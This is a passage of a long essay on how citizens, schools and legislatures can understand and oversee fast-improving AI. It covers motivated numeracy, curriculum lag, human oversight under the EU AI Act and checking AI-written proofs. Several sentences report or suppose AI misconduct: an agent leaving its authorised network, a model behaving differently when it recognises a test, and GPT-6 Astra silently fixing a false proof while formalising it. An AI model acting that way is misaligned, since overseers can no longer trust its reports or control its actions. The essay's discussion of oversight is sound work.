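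The forecasters were unusual, though. They all had at least a bachelor's degree, 83% were men, and they had volunteered and taken about two hours of tests before they started. They could also see their scores and compare them on a leaderboard, whereas voters get no score for believing a prediction they read, such as that AI will destroy half of all office jobs.

*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) recommends such contests to improve the openness and quality of public debate. A parliament could ask developers and their critics to forecast the same outcomes for the next year, such as the number of serious incidents the developers will report, and then publish both sets of scores. The scores would give laypeople a track record for each side, which Goldman said they often lack when choosing among experts.

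Judging forecasters by their Brier scores, where lower is better, would work poorly for catastrophes. A forecaster who says every year that there is no chance of a catastrophe gets a perfect 0 until one happens, while a colleague who says 1% gets 0.0002. The complacent forecaster could therefore score better for decades. Success on small questions is some evidence of good judgment about large ones, but it might not transfer to an unprecedented event.

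### Good with numbers and further apart

In politics, unlike in the tournament, it matters whose side a forecast helps, and the most serious doubt about teaching probability comes from an experiment on this point. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) asked 1,111 American adults to interpret a small table of results about either a skin cream or a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The researchers swapped the column headings so that the same numbers could show either that the cream or ban worked or that it made things worse.

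Policy data can be easy to misread. In an example from *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75. It rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. Someone who compares 223 with 107 will think that gun control increases crime. But crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control (223 of 298) and 84% of those without it (107 of 128), so the cities with gun control did better.

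In Kahan's experiment, 59% of people got the wrong answer. When the question was about a skin cream, people who were better with numbers did better, whatever their politics. When it was about a gun ban, numerical skill helped mostly if the right answer suited the person's own side. People whose politics fitted the data were more likely to answer correctly than those whose politics didn't, by 25 percentage points among less numerate people and 45 points among highly numerate people.

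Kahan and colleagues explain this with an argument that resembles rational ignorance. A person's mistaken belief about guns or the climate does her almost no harm, but disagreeing with her friends may harm her a good deal. She therefore benefits from thinking hard when the easy answer goes against her side, and from stopping when it agrees.

In an earlier study of climate change opinion, Kahan and others (2012) similarly found that Americans with more scientific knowledge and numerical skill were not more worried overall, but were more sharply divided along cultural lines. If opinion about AI followed the same pattern, a good course in probability might help people use statistics better when they argue about AI risk, but leave them more divided.

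### What happened when others tried it

The size of Kahan's effect was always uncertain. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, give or take 16, so it might have been as small as 4. Several later attempts did not find the effect. *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, by Ballarini and Sloman, found that people favoured their own side, but did not find that numerate people did so more than others. Kahan's own site, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), questioned whether that study was a convincing replication. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, also found no extra division among numerate Europeans.

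*A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by a Swedish team, did not clearly confirm Kahan's result. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand classify the replication's findings as mixed in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023).

Stagnaro and colleagues' experiment is the strongest evidence against Kahan. They registered their plan in advance, tested 2,355 Americans from a nationally representative panel, and confirmed with one of the original researchers that the sample was suitable. They used Kahan's numbers with five political topics, including gun control and immigration. People showed political bias, as they were 9 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their side. But more numerate people did better by the same amount whether or not the answer suited their side. On gun control, the bias appeared among the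 less numerate half and was nearly absent among the more numerate half, though that difference could be due to chance.

This makes it unlikely that numerical skill generally makes people more partisan when they read data. It doesn't refute the climate study, which measured people's existing opinions. Knowledgeable people may know better what their side believes. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* gave people two fictitious studies to judge, and more numerate people were better at telling them apart. It was inconclusive on whether they leaned more or less towards their existing attitudes.

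These experiments also compared people who already differed in numeracy and probably differed in other ways too. In *The Causal Impact of Objective Numeracy on Judgments*, Chesney, Shoots-Reinhard and Peters (2021) instead trained people in arithmetic, and the trainees' judgments of risk became more consistent. This is evidence about the effect of teaching, although consistent judgments can still be wrong.

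### Printing the percentages

Giving people clearer figures may help more than explaining how to calculate them. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which British adults interpreted a table like Kahan's, about whether allowing more Muslim prayer rooms in German towns increased support for extremism. People answered once without help and once with it. In the first experiment, the help was a paragraph that explained the calculation and gave the results. Accuracy rose, but the political bias shrank only slightly. In the second, the researchers printed the percentages in the table itself, and the bias shrank substantially.

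The likely reason is that many people skipped the paragraph. The main analysis of bias used only people with strongly authoritarian or strongly anti-authoritarian attitudes, about a third of each sample, so the result may differ for people in between. In the first experiment, the two groups also differed unexpectedly over the skin cream, which is a reason not to attribute every difference to politics.

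Percentages worked here because they put the two groups of towns, which differed in size, on the same scale. In the fraud example, percentages caused the confusion and counts removed it. A public body that reports on its AI systems would do well to print both. It could say that the system wrongly flagged 50 of 990 honest claimants, or 5%, and that 50 of the 59 people it flagged were innocent, or 85%. People could then understand the report without having taken the course, though someone would still have to make the public body publish it.

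### Is AI a partisan subject yet?

Even on Kahan's account, very few facts become signs of political loyalty. Americans do not split by party over whether antibiotics work or whether mobile phones emit dangerous radiation, and on such questions people with more scientific skill tend to use it well. So his worry applies to AI only as far as AI has become a partisan subject.

The Rutgers surveys suggest that this has partly happened, since Democrats and Republicans swapped positions on AI when the presidency changed hands. The swap shows that people take cues from their party, but an opinion that reverses in two years is not yet a settled part of anyone's identity.

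Most people in both parties still want strict regulation of AI, but that doesn't show that they would read the evidence fairly if a particular rule became a party cause. Researchers could test this with Kahan's method. They could give Democrats and Republicans a table showing whether benefits offices make fewer mistakes when they require a human to review every AI decision, and reverse the headings for half of each group. If both parties read this table as well as they read the skin cream table, teachers could still use AI examples in probability lessons without students looking for the answer their parents would prefer.

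## Whether schools can keep up with the speed of change

Counting cases will be as useful in 2040 as it was in 2001, but a teacher who takes her examples from AI will have to keep replacing them. Lippmann made much the same complaint about civics textbooks a century ago. The mismatch between the pace of curriculum change and the pace of AI can be described more exactly, because curriculum writers publish their timetables and METR publishes measurements of what the models can do.

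### A draft in 2025 and results in 2030

The AI Literacy Framework came out as a draft in May 2025 and in final form in June 2026. TeachAI's *Do Our Students Have the Knowledge and Skills that Matter* had given early 2026 as the date for the final version, so it was a few months late, a reasonable delay after such a wide consultation. The PISA test of media and AI literacy will take much longer.

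| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Draft of the AI Literacy Framework |
| June 2026 | Final framework |
| Early 2027 | Countries settle their own additions to PISA 2029 |
| 2028 | Field trial of the test |
| 2029 | Main test |
| Around autumn 2030 | First results (estimate) |

The last date is an estimate based on the previous round. NCES's *PISA 2022 & 2025 Schedule and Plans* lists spring 2025 as when American pupils were due to take PISA 2025, and OECD (2026) set the launch of the results for 8 September 2026, about 17 months later. The OECD plans further volumes for 2027, so some of the 2029 results may not appear until 2031. Pupils who take the test in 2029 were 11 or 12 when the draft framework appeared. Most will be 16 or 17 when ministers see their results, so any new lessons will go to younger children.

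PISA is slow for good reasons. The test will run in more than 90 countries and economies, according to Teacher magazine's *PISA 2029*, and the scores mean little unless pupils everywhere face equivalent questions, accurately translated. The OECD's *First Draft PISA 2029 Technical Standards* (2026) explains that a field trial is used to find out which questions are suitable for the main test. An AI model released in late 2028 will therefore come too late for questions about it to be trialled.

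Countries had already received the materials for the 2023 round of the IEA's international study of pupils' computer skills when ChatGPT was released in late 2022 (IEA, 2025). The IEA was still able to ask school principals in 2023 what they thought of generative AI, which suggests that a questionnaire for principals is easier to change at the last minute than a test for pupils.

### How far AI can move in 13 months

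METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) lists a 50% time horizon of 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 214 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, twelve times the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year earlier. However, METR corrected its method in between and cut some recent values by up to 20%.

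Estimates of the doubling time differ. METR's January figures are 89 days for models since 2024 and 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts it at roughly four months, and the UK's AI Security Institute (May 2026) got a similar figure for the tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The table applies each rate to the two intervals in the curriculum timetable as a calculation, not a forecast.

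| Doubling time | Rise from draft to final framework (13 months) | Rise from draft to PISA test (4 years) | A one-hour task in 2025 becomes, by 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 22 times | 87,000 times | a whole career |
| 4 months | 9.5 times | 4,100 times | two years' work |
| 196 days | 4 times | 175 times | a month's work |

Even at the slowest rate, the models' time horizon quadrupled while the framework went from draft to final text. The four-year column is more useful for showing how uncertain the future is. Someone writing a lesson for 2029 can't know whether AI will be able to do a month's work or a career's, and growth may not continue at any of these rates. Toby Ord expects growth to slow appreciably from 2027.

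The time horizon also covers mainly software tasks, and METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tests. A ninefold rise doesn't mean that AI is nine times better at ranking housing applicants or that nine tenths of a curriculum is wrong. It does mean that any statement about what AI cannot yet do should include a date.

### One sixtieth of adults a year

School reform reaches the electorate slowly, even if the lessons are perfect. If people spend about 60 years as adults, each year's school leavers make up about one sixtieth of the adult population. After ten years, about one sixth of adults would have had the new lessons, and after 30 years, about half would. Young adults also tend to vote less than older ones, so people who had the lessons would cast an even smaller share of the votes.

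Lessons about AI go out of date. If adulthood lasts about 60 years, then once schools have taught a subject long enough for all adults to have studied it, the share whose lessons are still accurate is the number of years a lesson stays accurate divided by 60. If a lesson on what chatbots can do stays accurate for three years, only 5% of adults will have an up-to-date one at any time, however well schools teach it. If a lesson stays accurate for 30 years, half of adults can have an up-to-date one.

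This may be too gloomy, because pupils talk to their parents. In *Closing Gaps in Political Communication and Knowledge* (2000), Michael McDevitt and Steven Chaffee found signs that pupils in an American civics programme called Kids Voting got their parents to follow politics more closely, particularly in poorer families. But homework about an election is easier to discuss at home than homework about a benefits algorithm, because people are already talking about the election.

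Adult courses could avoid the wait. The best-known one on AI is Finland's *Elements of AI*, which the University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor put online in 2018. They wanted to teach the basics to 1% of Finns, or about 55,000 people, which is roughly the number who leave school in Finland each year. By January 2019, eight months after the launch, about 10,500 people had finished the course, at least 4,000 of them abroad, according to *Politico*. At most 6,500 of them were therefore in Finland, or a little over one Finn in a thousand. The course has since had more than a million sign-ups worldwide.

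Sign-ups are a poor measure of learning. *The MOOC Pivot* (Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) found that only about 3% of participants in free online courses from Harvard and MIT completed their course in 2017–18, compared with 46% of those who had paid for the option of a certificate. Many of the others had probably only wanted to look around. At these rates, a government that announces a million enrolments may have taught 30,000 people or 460,000.

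Libraries reach people who would never enrol at Harvard. In 2016 the Pew Research Center found that 48% of Americans aged 16 or over had visited a public library in the past year, and that 27% of those visitors had attended a class, programme or lecture there. That is about one in eight Americans in this age group, which is a rough ceiling on the share a library course on AI could reach.

Broadcasters can correct what they tell people about AI within a day, while schools may have to wait for the next textbook. When home computers arrived in Britain, the BBC made television series about them from 1982 and put its name on a computer, the BBC Micro, which sold more than a million units. The Annenberg surveys also suggest that people pick up facts about government while the news keeps repeating them. But people choose what they watch, and those least interested in AI can avoid programmes about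 it.

None of these routes combines reach, speed and depth. A mini-public can study a current question in a few days, but it includes only a few dozen people at a time. In June 2025 the British government and a group of large companies promised to train 7.5 million workers in AI by 2030. That would reach many people fairly quickly, but the training is in using AI at work and covers little about holding anyone to account for it.

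### Teachers who are still learning

Schools have started sooner than the official timetable suggests. *Are AI Literacy Lessons Now the Norm?* (Langreo, 2026) reports a survey of 499 American teachers, principals and district leaders from December 2025 and January 2026. Nearly 8 in 10 said that high school students in their district were getting lessons on what AI is and how to use it responsibly. The figure was 73% for grades 6 to 8, nearly 4 in 10 for grades 4 and 5, and 8% for the youngest children.

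These figures are encouraging, but they count educators who know of some lessons in their district, not pupils who have had them. Educators would answer yes whether their district had one optional course or a compulsory one. Benjamin Riley, who runs a think tank on how generative AI works, complains in the same article that such lessons mention the technology's downsides only perfunctorily.

Teachers' preparation is less advanced. Rostan's *Your AILit Framework is Here!* cites the OECD's 2024 survey of teachers, in which one in three used AI and three in four said they lacked the knowledge and skills to teach with it. The summary doesn't specify whether the three in four are of all teachers or only of those who don't use AI, which would be about half of all teachers. The survey is also two years old, and it asked about teaching with AI. A teacher could still explain who is accountable for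 a wrong decision without using AI in class.

*Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* (Gecker and Bynum, 2026) reports that 37 American states had published AI guidance for schools by August 2026. South Carolina had not, so Charleston's school district, which has 50,000 students, wrote its own policy. The district spent about a year writing the policy and consulting teachers, students and parents, and began the training in the 2026 school year. Students had told the district that they were already using AI everywhere without guidance.

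Utah has gone furthest in training teachers. Its AI education specialist, Matt Winters, trained more than 7,000 in a year, almost a third of the state's public school teachers. At that rate, Utah needs about three years to train every teacher once, and by then the first group's training will be two years old. A team of eight travelled the state and gave over 150 sessions on a $500,000 grant from a local healthcare provider, or about $3,300 a session. That is cheap, but it depended on a donor, and districts without one may get no training.

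Written policies, like lessons, can go out of date. Pattie Morales, who is in charge of technology at a school for Native American children in Wisconsin, says that schools often write rules for tools that will be updated or replaced before anyone approves the rules (in *Finding Our Way Forward*). Part of the answer may be to write the rules, and much of the curriculum, without naming particular tools.

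### The misspelled map

Gecker and Bynum describe a demonstration at the Charleston training in which the instructor, Amanda Bickerstaff, asked an AI tool to create a map of the world. The audience gasped and laughed at the result, which labeled Mali "Mail", Egypt "Sopth" and Libya "Africa". Bickerstaff recommended the demonstration to anyone who wants children not to trust these tools too much.

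Showing pupils an AI-generated map that misspells Egypt is memorable and takes a minute, but it works only until the tool spells the labels correctly. A teacher who repeats the demonstration after that will get a perfect map, and her class may conclude that the problem has gone away. Even while it works, pupils may learn the wrong lesson, because they catch this mistake by already knowing how to spell Egypt and would not notice the mistakes that matter most.

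Some of the AI Literacy Framework's statements could become outdated in the same way, such as its claim that AI lacks critical thinking, context and originality. The interactive AILit Framework cites four works published between 2016 and 2023 in support of the claim, and links it to four competences, including deciding whether to accept an AI output and whether to use AI at all. Some parts of the claim are easier to refute than others. A new model is unlikely to settle whether AI has emotions, but if "originality" means producing a proof that nobody had thought of, a single result could refute the claim.

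*Shaping Future Success* (Piacentini, 2025), written by one of the PISA test's developers and published in December 2025, said that AI was particularly strong at PISA's reading tasks, while humans "still hold the edge in mathematics". Five months earlier, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Both can be true, since PISA's maths questions often rely on diagrams, which earlier models read poorly. But a pupil taught in 2026 that people are better than AI at maths would have been badly misled.

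| What a pupil learns | What would make it out of date |
|---|---|
| AI misspells the names of countries on maps | A better image generator |
| People are better than AI at maths | Probably already out of date |
| Which office hears appeals about housing | A reorganisation or a new law |
| A company gains if people overlook its product's faults | Almost nothing |
| A test that outsiders can repeat is better evidence than one they can't | Almost nothing |
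| Somebody must have the power to order a change | Almost nothing |

The third row shows that civic knowledge also goes out of date. The EU amended its AI Act in 2026, two years after adopting it, and the Los Angeles housing agency stopped working down from the highest scores. A shelter resident who had memorised the old cut-offs would have had to start again, but she could have found out the new rule herself if she had learned to ask how the agency sets priorities and who can reassess her.

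Morales's lessons contain both material that will date and material that should last. Her second-graders sort buttons by size, colour or shape and look for ambiguous ones that might confuse a machine, which teaches them why training data needs clear labels. Older pupils study data centres in Wisconsin. They learn that US AI data centres could need up to 32 billion gallons of water a year by 2028, an estimate that will soon be revised. They also ask who benefits, who bears the cost, and whether Native Nations have had a meaningful say. They could ask the same questions about a dam or a mine.

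### Principles without facts

Some educators therefore want schools to concentrate on principles. Lisa Rodgers, whose organisation is developing the PISA 2029 test, says a good assessment of AI literacy measures whether students can engage critically and responsibly, rather than whether they can use particular tools (The Educator's *World’s biggest education test to assess students on AI literacy*). Principles also suit teachers, who can master them once and teach them for years. Some are already well tested. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues point out that media literacy has an established body of knowledge, while AI literacy is "a relatively new field".

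The objection is that principles alone don't tell anyone how much to worry. Suppose a council lets an AI agent answer letters about housing benefit, on the sound principle that an officer must check its work. If the agent can finish only short jobs, the officer checks each letter as it is written and can catch a misunderstanding by the second one. If it can finish a week's work, she gets 400 letters on Friday that may all contain the same mistake. The same principle protects people much better in the first case. To see this, a councillor has to know roughly what current agents can do.

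People who reason well from old facts can go badly wrong. In *Factfulness* (2018), the Swedish physician Hans Rosling described giving nearly 12,000 people in 14 countries a quiz on subjects such as poverty and vaccination. On average they got two of the first 12 questions right, fewer than the four expected from random guessing. Rosling had long blamed outdated knowledge, but later came to think that a taste for dramatic stories explained more of the errors. Outdated facts and dramatic stories about AI are both plentiful, so someone who remembers the misspelled map and someone who remembers the olympiad medals could each be confidently wrong, in opposite directions.

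The two sides disagree mainly about what people do when they lack current facts, and less about what to teach. Principles are enough if people recognize what they don't know and look it up. If they instead rely on whatever they last heard, principles may only help them argue for it more articulately. The Rutgers survey gives some reason to worry about the second outcome, since daily AI users felt much better informed than other people but knew little more.

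Schools could teach the principles as the permanent part of a course and put current facts in a short supplement updated every year. The supplement would date each claim about what AI can do, name the tool and give a way to check it. The map would then make a better lesson. A class could enter the same request every September, keep the results, and see how quickly the mistakes disappear and which ones remain. Rostan notes that the framework's licence lets anyone adapt it, so a ministry or a teachers' association could add a supplement without waiting for a second edition. Broadcasters and libraries could use the same text for adults. Somebody independent of the developers would have to write the supplement, though, and keep updating it every year after the initial enthusiasm faded.

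### What a slowdown would buy

The other way to close the gap is to slow the technology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed that AI companies take in outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match that commitment.

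Others reject the idea of a general slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry doesn't need one, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported. On this view, each company can hold back a product that isn't ready. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. Opponents can also argue that a delay would postpone medical and scientific benefits, and that countries that slow down will lose ground to those that don't. A citizen might also suspect that a leading developer has less to lose from a general slowdown than a company trying to catch up.

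If a slowdown lengthened the doubling time from four months to eight, the rise that occurred during the framework's 13-month revision would take 26 months. Facts about AI would probably stay accurate for longer, and if lessons stayed useful for six years instead of three, the share of adults with an up-to-date one could eventually rise from 5% to 10%. But a complete pause of one year would let schools teach only one more year of school-leavers, who make up less than 2% of adults. Schools would need a 30-year pause to educate half the electorate before AI advanced further, and neither Amodei nor Altman has suggested one that long.

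An extra year would help smaller groups much more. Utah could train another third of its teachers, a parliament could finish a law, and a citizens' assembly could meet and report while its evidence was still current. Evaluators could test one generation of models properly before the next arrived. The public would still have to find out whether developers had slowed down, which would be difficult because a company can train a model for months before anyone outside hears of it.

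## What laypeople can check when systems exceed the experts

If AI stopped improving, courses on it would no longer go out of date. But even if every adult took one, citizens would still face outputs that nobody, including experts, could judge. An AI system might write a proof that no mathematician can follow, or recommend a pension reform for reasons no economist had considered.

### What an overseer needs

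Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person who supervises an AI system reduces its risks only if she meets four conditions. She needs causal power, which is the power to make a real difference to the system or its effects, and a broken stop button wouldn't give her that. She needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough to recognise a risk and what would reduce it. She needs self-control, so that she can choose an action and carry it out. Someone who monitors driverless cars may lack it if the work is so dull that her mind wanders. She also needs fitting intentions, because a racist who supervises a university's admissions software could use that power to make it less fair.

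These conditions were meant for people who supervise a system directly, but they fit a voter fairly well too.

| Condition | A voter | An official who reviews the system's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Almost none alone, more in a campaign | Can change a decision, if the software and her manager let her |
| Epistemic access | Whatever somebody publishes | The case in front of her, but often not the overall pattern |
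| Self-control | Free to decide, but busy with other things | Hard to stay attentive through 300 similar cases a day |
| Fitting intentions | May care more about her party than about the system | May care more about clearing the queue |

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is also morally responsible for the result. An official who can only click "approve" therefore shouldn't take the blame for a bad decision. People in that position seem to sense this. *Don't blame me* (2026) found in an experiment that overseers with no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one.

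An overseer needs to know only enough for her task. She can stop an agent that has left its authorised network even if she doesn't understand the code it was writing. It is much harder for her to decide whether to follow advice from an AI system with more knowledge than she has.

### When overriding makes things worse

Suppose an official who gets 90% of yes-or-no cases right supervises a system that gets 99% right, and their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 cases, the system makes 10 mistakes, and she disagrees with it on 9 of them. But she also disagrees with it on 99 of the 990 cases it gets right. If she overrides the system whenever she disagrees, there will be 100 mistakes instead of 10, and only 9 of her 108 overrides will be improvements.

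Sterz and colleagues note that automation bias is especially likely when a system works well, because it is then rational for people to pay attention to something else. This makes the bias harder to condemn. After a long time without trouble, people may become careless and miss the rare case in which they are needed.

Training doesn't reliably prevent this. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken 20 hours of AI training, which included evaluating a model's answers critically. That is more than twice what Beijing requires of pupils in a year. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the others. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that bad advice was worse than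 no advice.

Experience helps experts catch an AI system's mistakes, but not enough. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%. When it was correct, both groups were right about 80% of the time.

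Overseers do better when they have information that the system lacks. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied staff who screened child welfare calls in an American county, where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. They had heard the callers and could look up other records, so they had some independent evidence.

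Managers can also make oversight better or worse. The system's answer may influence an official less if she records her own judgment before seeing it, although people tend to dislike working this way. An official who has to write a report every time she overrides the system may stop overriding it.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that most of the evidence shows people cannot reliably catch an algorithm's errors and biases, so rules that require human oversight give a false sense of security. A government can buy a flawed system, assign an official to oversee it, and call it safe. Such rules also make the supplier and the politicians who approved the purchase less accountable. Green would require institutions to have evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on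 them to do so.

The child welfare case suggests that Green is a little too pessimistic about today's routine systems. That pessimism is more justified for systems that exceed the experts, because there may be no one left who knows something the system has missed.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems, such as those that decide who is eligible for public benefits. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to the job must be able to:

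- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest, according to the National Law Review.

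The list gives an overseer causal power and some epistemic access, but Sterz and colleagues point out that it omits understanding the system's input, which can matter as much as understanding the output. It also barely deals with intentions, although the Act's fines give companies a reason to comply. An overseer who is aware of automation bias may still be unable to resist it.

Of the oversight requirements in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the stop button remains the most workable when systems become very capable, because pressing it takes no special expertise, though the overseer still has to know when to press it. Article 14 also does little for voters, since it doesn't require anyone to publish how often officials override a system or whether they were right.

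### Hard to find, easy to check

Sometimes a person can check an answer that she could never have found. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,633. Anyone told the answer is 89 and 97 can check it in a minute, whether it came from a mathematician, a liar or an AI system.

The same is true of some public decisions. If software assigns 20 families to 20 flats, a tenant can check whether each family has enough bedrooms. She cannot easily check that no better assignment exists, because there are about 2.4 quintillion ways to match them. A council that only promises to follow its rules is therefore much easier to oversee than one that claims to have found the best possible assignment.

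Checking an answer is easier than producing one when people agree on what counts as correct and the answer comes with everything they need to test it. Mathematics probably comes closest to meeting both conditions.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. Many of the proofs also exist in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote a proof if Lean accepts it.

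Somebody does have to check that the formal statement means what the company claims. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is divisible by 7, but the statement is true only because no such numbers exist. A mistake like this is easy to see in one line of English but much harder in a statement that depends on hundreds of technical definitions.

The written proof can also differ from the one that the computer checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². A pupil could find the mistake by trying x = 0, where the original expression equals 1 and the factorised one equals −1. When asked to turn the argument into Lean, Astra used the correct factors without saying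 so and produced a valid proof, which did not show that the written argument was correct.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's most famous result, a September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For example, one estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest version in the Lean code needs five. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. One of them, Anders Hansen, thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The Lean code can therefore give the public good reason to believe the theorem, even if it doesn't give them the same reason to believe the paper.

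Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that only about 42% of the main results in the October release had a Lean version. The rest need human readers. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found only seven relevant and one formally verified. With hundreds of manuscripts arriving at once, mathematicians may not have time to read even the ones they could understand.

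Lean also can't check how the company got the results. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, but it published neither the prompts nor the model. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland said people should treat such claims as unverified until others can repeat them. Nobody outside the company can check a proof that it keeps to itself. Later in October, OpenAI claimed a partial solution to another famous problem, on Yang–Mills theory, but left the 1,147-page proof with a committee of five physicists.

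This case is still fairly hopeful for laypeople. They need specialists to read the formal statement, but reading it is much less work than following the proof, and specialists who dislike OpenAI can do it too.

### Thirty years without a flood

Policy advice is much harder to check. Suppose an AI system advises a coastal city to replace its sea wall with a salt marsh, and predicts that this will cut the annual chance of a serious flood from 2% to 1%. Critics think the chance will stay at 2%. The city builds the marsh and has no serious flood for 30 years.

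This would happen about 74% of the time if the system was right and 55% of the time if the critics were. A resident who initially thought each side equally likely to be right should now put the chance that the system was right at 58%. She has learned very little in three decades, and the mayor who took the advice has probably retired by then.

There is no equivalent of Lean for this problem. A computer could check the flood model's arithmetic, but not whether the model leaves out something important about the coast. A second AI system could look for flaws, but it has no data from the next 30 years either.

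Residents can still make the decision easier to check. They can ask for predictions that can be tested sooner, such as how much the marsh will weaken next winter's waves, and try the marsh on one stretch of coast before removing the wall. Success in the first winters would be some evidence that the advice is right, though the results may be different in storms that come once in 50 years. Residents can also see which streets would flood first if the advice were wrong. It is up to them to decide whether the savings justify that risk, however capable the system is.

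### How legislatures control central banks and armies

Optimists point out that democracies already oversee institutions whose work most politicians could not do. Few members of Congress could set an interest rate, but the chair of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, has to report to them twice a year. The governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter of explanation if inflation misses the 2% target by more than one percentage point. Newspaper readers can check whether inflation is on target even if they don't know how to control it.

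Elected officials control armies in similar ways. The American constitution prevents Congress from funding the army for more than two years at a time, so generals have to keep asking for money. President Harry Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur in 1951, although he had less military expertise. German soldiers can complain directly to a parliamentary commissioner. A legislature could likewise pay for audits of AI systems, refuse to buy a model, order a company to withdraw it, or require developers to report what their systems do.

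These powers have limits even for human institutions. The Federal Reserve funds itself, so Congress can't cut its budget in the ordinary way, and the law bars Congress's auditors from reviewing its interest rate decisions. Legislatures also often notice a problem only after the damage is done.

The stronger reply is that central banks and armies are made of people. A governor can testify, and a colleague who disagrees can contradict him. A soldier can refuse an order or report a crime, as the American veteran Ron Ridenhour did in 1969 when he wrote to politicians about the My Lai massacre in Vietnam. Copies of one AI model are not independent witnesses in this way. People also fear prison and disgrace, but nobody knows how to punish a model in a way that would deter it. Legislators can usually find a retired general or a rival economist to advise them too, but if a system outperforms every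 expert, they have no human equal to consult.

Developers, however, also have employees who can testify, leak documents and go to prison. Oversight through employees should work well as long as they know what the systems are doing, but it will work less well if AI systems do most of the work and write the reports about it. On the other hand, overseers can run the same test on software a thousand times, keep a complete log, or go back to an earlier version, none of which they can do with a general. A model that recognises a test may still behave differently during it.

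The comparison therefore supports oversight by people less skilled than the system, provided they can get evidence from outside it and still have the power to stop it.

### What a citizen could inspect in 2026

In 2026 American officials and companies announced several arrangements that could supply outside evidence about frontier models. Citizens will see only part of it.

| Arrangement | What the public gets | What it may not see |
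|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit law | A summary and a redacted copy of each yearly audit, from 2028 | The redacted passages |
| California auditor registry | A way to identify registered auditors | What those auditors found |
| Evaluators inside laboratories | Whatever their agreements let them publish | Confidential tests and results |
| White House accord | A one-page list of promises | The auditors' reports |

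Illinois offers laypeople the most to check. Its law applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Each developer must hire an independent auditor every year and publish the summary and redacted report within 30 days of receiving it. The report must describe the auditor's methods, any conflicts of interest and major departures from the rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The state must also give the public a way to report serious safety incidents.

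The developer decides what to redact, for reasons such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the attorney general and the state's emergency agency receive the redacted version too. Some redaction is reasonable, since a full description of a security hole would help attackers, but a company could also use it to hide an embarrassing result.

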